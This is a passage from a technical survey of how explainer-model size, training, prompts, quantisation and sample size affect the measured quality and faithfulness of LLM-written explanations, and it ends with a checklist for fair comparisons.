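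*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found the steepest trend. In a counterfactual self-explanation, a model describes how an input would have to change for its answer to change. After adjusting for dataset, model family and prompt, the study found that each doubling in model size doubled the odds of a faithful explanation. If this trend held, a model family whose explanations were faithful 30% of the time at 8 billion parameters would reach about 79% at 70 billion. But a model that edits text well could succeed without special knowledge of itself, by writing a change that would alter any competent reader's answer.

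*Lie to Me* (2026) found almost no relation between size and faithfulness in 12 reasoning models from several developers, as judged by a Claude Sonnet model. Size accounted for only 7% of the variation. The study counted only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. GPT-OSS-120B has just 5.1 billion of these but was faithful 84.9% of the time, while QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, with 32 billion each, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Within the OLMo family, the larger model was much more faithful than the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 56.9%.

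Differences in training could produce gaps like the one between the two 32-billion-parameter models. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained 13B models on examples of self-explanations built from the models' own predictions. This raised faithfulness by 0.09 to 0.29, depending on the style of explanation, with no change in model size. Training on the correct answers instead often raised faithfulness by less than 0.01 or lowered it.

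## Other differences between models that look like an effect of size

Training made the 13B models just described more faithful without changing their size. The models that researchers compare as explainers also differ in training, age, prompt, numerical precision and style of answer. Any of these can change a score, and in a comparison of one small model with one large one, the change will look like an effect of size.

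### Sizes that developers keep private

Researchers can only guess which closed model is larger, and price is an unreliable guide. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fuzzing 100,000 features costs $676 with Llama 3.1 70B and about $6,200 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the same number of tokens. If price were proportional to parameter count, Claude would have roughly 640 billion parameters, and its near-tie with Llama as an explainer would be good evidence that explanation quality plateaus with size. But Claude's price also covers its developer's profit and research costs, while many companies host Llama and compete on price. If Claude is close to Llama's size, the tie is not evidence about explainers above 70 billion parameters.

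A published parameter count can also be ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token, so it is 84 times as large as an 8B model by total parameters but less than five times as large by active parameters.

### Training, age and reasoning ability

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. This post-training can greatly affect how well the model explains features. In Li and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B explained features better than the base version. Newer models also tend to have better training data and methods than older ones of the same size, and many have extra training in reasoning.

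*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside interpretability, shows how these differences combine. It used language models to explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use to readers with no technical background. Its factorial design crossed four forecasting models, three options for supporting evidence (importance scores from LIME, those from a similar method called SHAP, or neither), three language models and eight prompts. Leaving out a few combinations that made no sense gave 660 explanations. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each one from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

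| Explainer | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.71 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.78 |
| GPT-4o | 4.73 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.39 | 3.99 |
| Effect size of the choice of explainer ($\omega^2$) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The effect size, omega squared, estimates the share of the variation in ratings that goes with a factor:

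$$\omega^2=\frac{d\,(F-1)}{d\,(F-1)+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of explanations, $d$ is the number of options minus one, and $F$ compares the variation between options with the variation within them. For relevance to experts, $F$ was 332, $d$ was 2 and $n$ was 660, which gives an effect of 0.50. The choice between SHAP, LIME and no importance scores had an effect of 0.02 on relevance to experts.

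The choice of language model therefore had the largest effect, but this doesn't show that size was the cause. DeepSeek-R1 has far more parameters than Llama 3 8B, but it is also newer, comes from another developer and was trained specifically for reasoning. Three models are too few to tell which of these differences produced the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were level on accuracy, so the whole effect on that measure comes from Llama's lower score. Lukassen and colleagues also cite *XForecast* (2024), an earlier study of forecast explanations, which found that a language model's skill at numerical reasoning mattered more than its size.

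An effect size also depends on which options researchers compare. Three similar language models would have produced a small effect of model choice, and including a worse set of importance scores might have made the choice of scores look more important. The 660 explanations cover only 12 forecasts, for three weeks of one household's electricity use, so they provide less information than 660 independent cases would.

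DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations and was also one of the two judges, along with GPT-4. Averaging the two judges' scores halves the effect of any bias in one of them, so DeepSeek-R1 would have had to favour its own explanations by 0.74 points for that bias alone to produce its average lead of 0.37 over GPT-4o. GPT-4 may also have favoured GPT-4o's explanations, which would have offset some of DeepSeek-R1's bias. Neither judge was a Llama model.

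The same study shows how the mix of models can distort a result. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts made explanations worse, but they gave those prompts only to GPT-4o and Llama, the two lower-scoring models, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons before answering anyway. GPT-4o and Llama averaged 4.10 over all eight prompts and 4.09 with the two chain-of-thought prompts, so their average with the other six must also have been about 4.10. For these two models, chain-of-thought prompts made almost no difference.

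### Prompts that suit one model

The best prompt in the forecast study depended heavily on the language model. The interaction between prompt and model had an effect size of 0.28 to 0.41, though this estimate is rough because of the missing chain-of-thought combinations. A researcher who gives every model the same prompt may be measuring how well that prompt suits each model.

Paulo and colleagues chose their standard settings, including the 40 examples and the 32-token excerpts, in experiments with Llama 3.1 70B. They then compared that model with other explainers using a prompt developed for it, and they say that Claude might have done better with its own prompt. They also expect that a much more powerful explainer could handle longer excerpts, so a larger model could have an advantage that would not show up in a test with short ones.

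Puri and colleagues varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, which gives a measure of how much a prompt can matter. The explainer was apparently GPT-4o mini, because the scores with two worked examples almost match that model's scores in their comparison of explainers.

| Explainer and prompt | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
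| 2 worked examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 20 worked examples | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o in the comparison of explainers | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

If the first three rows do come from GPT-4o mini, a longer prompt helped as much as switching to GPT-4o. A change of prompt can therefore produce a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 in clarity. This doesn't show that the smaller model had caught up, because GPT-4o might also have improved with 20 worked examples.

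Results about prompts don't always carry over between studies either. Puri and colleagues got slightly better explanations by listing each word with its activation than by marking the active words, and note that Choi and colleagues found the opposite. Prompts had the largest effect in Lee and colleagues' human ratings, described earlier, where a better prompt nearly closed the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

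### Models stored at lower precision

Researchers often shrink a large open model to fit their hardware. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and the 8B model about 16. Quantising the 70B model to 4 bits rounds every parameter to one of 16 levels, which reduces the model to about 35 gigabytes but adds small errors throughout its calculations.

Both Paulo and colleagues and Puri and colleagues ran their 70B explainer at 4 bits, and neither compared it with the same model at full precision. If the smaller Llamas ran at 16 bits, any loss of quality from the lower precision affected only the 70B model. The true gap between 8B and 70B would then be wider than the published one, and the 70B scores would be a weaker guide to how well a model of that size can do at full precision. The developers of the closed models don't disclose the precision they use.

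### Format, refusals and length

A small model may understand a feature and still fail to answer in the required format. Puri and colleagues found this when they used Llama 3.2 1B as an explainer. They also tested the same models as raters, and the paper lists only 8.8% of the 1B model's ratings as valid, compared with 72% for the 3B model and 83% for the 8B model. The 1B model agreed with GPT-4o on 64% of the texts that lacked the concept, which made up 85% of the set, so the software probably could not use the invalid ratings and left them out of the 64%. Software that forces answers into a fixed format could remove much of this handicap without a larger model.

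Some models may also refuse to describe features that respond to violent or sexual text. Suppose a model refuses for 2% of features, and researchers give those features 0.51, the score of a random explanation, instead of a typical 0.76. The model's average falls by 0.005, half the gap between the 70B Llama and Claude on fuzzing. If researchers drop the refused features instead, the models' averages cover different sets of features. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the number of refusals and comparing scores only on features that every model explained.

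Explanation length is harder to control for. Paulo and colleagues ask for short explanations, but their scoring doesn't account for whether a model complies. A longer explanation gives a model more chances to name the right pattern, but also more chances to confuse the scorer. Language models that judge quality directly tend to rate longer answers higher, so Lukassen and colleagues limited explanations to 200 words and six bullet points. A similar limit for feature descriptions would show whether a larger explainer describes features better or just at greater length.

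### Comparisons within one model family

Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes differences between developers, and often differences in training data and age. Few experiments on explainers do this cleanly.

The two Llama 3.1 models in Paulo and colleagues' study are the best example. That comparison is still affected by rounding and by a prompt chosen for the larger model, which bias the results in opposite directions, and by the suspicious 8B figures discussed earlier. Schwettmann and colleagues' two Llama 2 models also came from the same release, and they scored nearly the same.

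In Puri and colleagues' comparison, only the 1B and 3B Llamas belong to the same release, and the 1B model's formatting failures explain part of the wide gap between them. The step from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B brought smaller gains, but it also involved a newer release and 4-bit rounding. Meng and colleagues' Gemma 3 explainers also share a family, but the larger one needed an adapter to read the smaller models' features.

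These comparisons suggest that explanations improve a lot with size among very small models, and modestly from there up to 70 billion parameters. None of them includes a larger model of the same family, so they can't show whether the benefit stops there.

### How many features a comparison needs

Some published differences are small enough to be due to chance. The smallest difference a study can detect depends on how much scores vary between features and on whether both explainers describe the same features.

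The middle half of the 70B Llama's fuzzing scores spans 0.19. In a bell-shaped distribution, that range is about 1.35 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.14. If both explainers describe the same features, easy features tend to score well for both and hard ones badly, and this shared variation cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two sets of scores, the differences have a standard deviation of

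$$\sigma_d=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8. Then $\sigma_d$ is about 0.089. The number of features needed to detect a true gap of $\delta$ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A gap of 0.06 takes about 17 features, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 620. Halving the gap quadruples the number of features.

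The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. The intraclass correlations that van der Ben and colleagues found between two explainers support it for detection but not for fuzzing. Their version of the intraclass correlation counts a constant gap between explainers as disagreement, so the ordinary correlation may be somewhat higher. The table uses the same $\sigma$ throughout.

| Correlation between the explainers' scores | Features for a gap of 0.06 | Gap of 0.03 | Gap of 0.01 |
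|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (assumed) | 17 | 69 | 620 |
| 0.30 (fuzzing, Pythia-160M) | 60 | 240 | 2,200 |
| 0.13 (fuzzing, Apertus-8B) | 75 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 0 (different features for each explainer) | 86 each | 350 each | 3,100 each |

These numbers apply to averages. Paulo and colleagues report medians, which vary more from sample to sample, so the same precision requires roughly 50% more features.

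With more than 500 features, the 0.06 gap between the 8B and 70B Llamas is far larger than chance would produce, provided the 8B figures are right. The 0.01 gap between the 70B model and Claude is too small to detect. The 95% margin of error for the average difference on fuzzing is between 0.008 and 0.016, so chance does not explain why Claude showed no gain of 0.06. If Claude really was that much better, the prompt or the scorer must have masked the difference.

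The comparison with a person is weaker because it covers only 100 features. The smallest gap it could reliably detect is about 0.025 if the correlation was 0.8, and about 0.05 if the correlation was 0.13. The claim that the models match a person on fuzzing and detection holds only to within these margins.

Puri and colleagues found a clarity gap of 0.07 between the 70B Llama and GPT-4o across 1,000 features. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Even with that much variation and no correlation between the two models' scores, the gap would be about three times its standard error. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain it, but the prompt, the judge or the 4-bit rounding still could.

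Much smaller samples are common. *SAGE* (2025) compares explanations from a system of GPT-5 agents with Neuronpedia's on ten features per layer. If its scores varied like Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores, a test on ten features could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.08 or more, even with a correlation of 0.8. The comparison also changes both the model and the method, because the agents design their own tests and revise their explanations.

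Adding features doesn't fix every source of error. When van der Ben and colleagues kept the same explainer but drew a different random set of activating texts, the intraclass correlation for detection dropped to 0.18 and 0.07. If two explainers get different random examples, testing them on the same features loses most of its benefit, and the number of features needed approaches the values in the bottom row of the table.

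### A checklist for a fair test

A study that wants to isolate the effect of explainer size should:

- Use one model family from one release, with at least four sizes, so that a curve with a ceiling can be told apart from steady growth.
- Run every size at the same numerical precision, or run one size at both precisions to measure the loss.
- Tune the prompt separately for each size, trying the same number of candidates for each and choosing on features that the final test leaves out. Reporting the scores with a shared prompt as well would show how much the tuning contributed.
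- Give every explainer the same features and the same example texts, and repeat the whole comparison with several random draws of texts.
- Keep one scorer throughout, and rescore a sample with a strong model from another family.
- Set a length limit, and report each model's refusals, formatting failures and average explanation length.
- Publish the score of every feature, with a confidence interval for the paired difference between each size and the next. To claim a plateau, the interval should be narrow enough to exclude any gain that would justify paying for the larger model.
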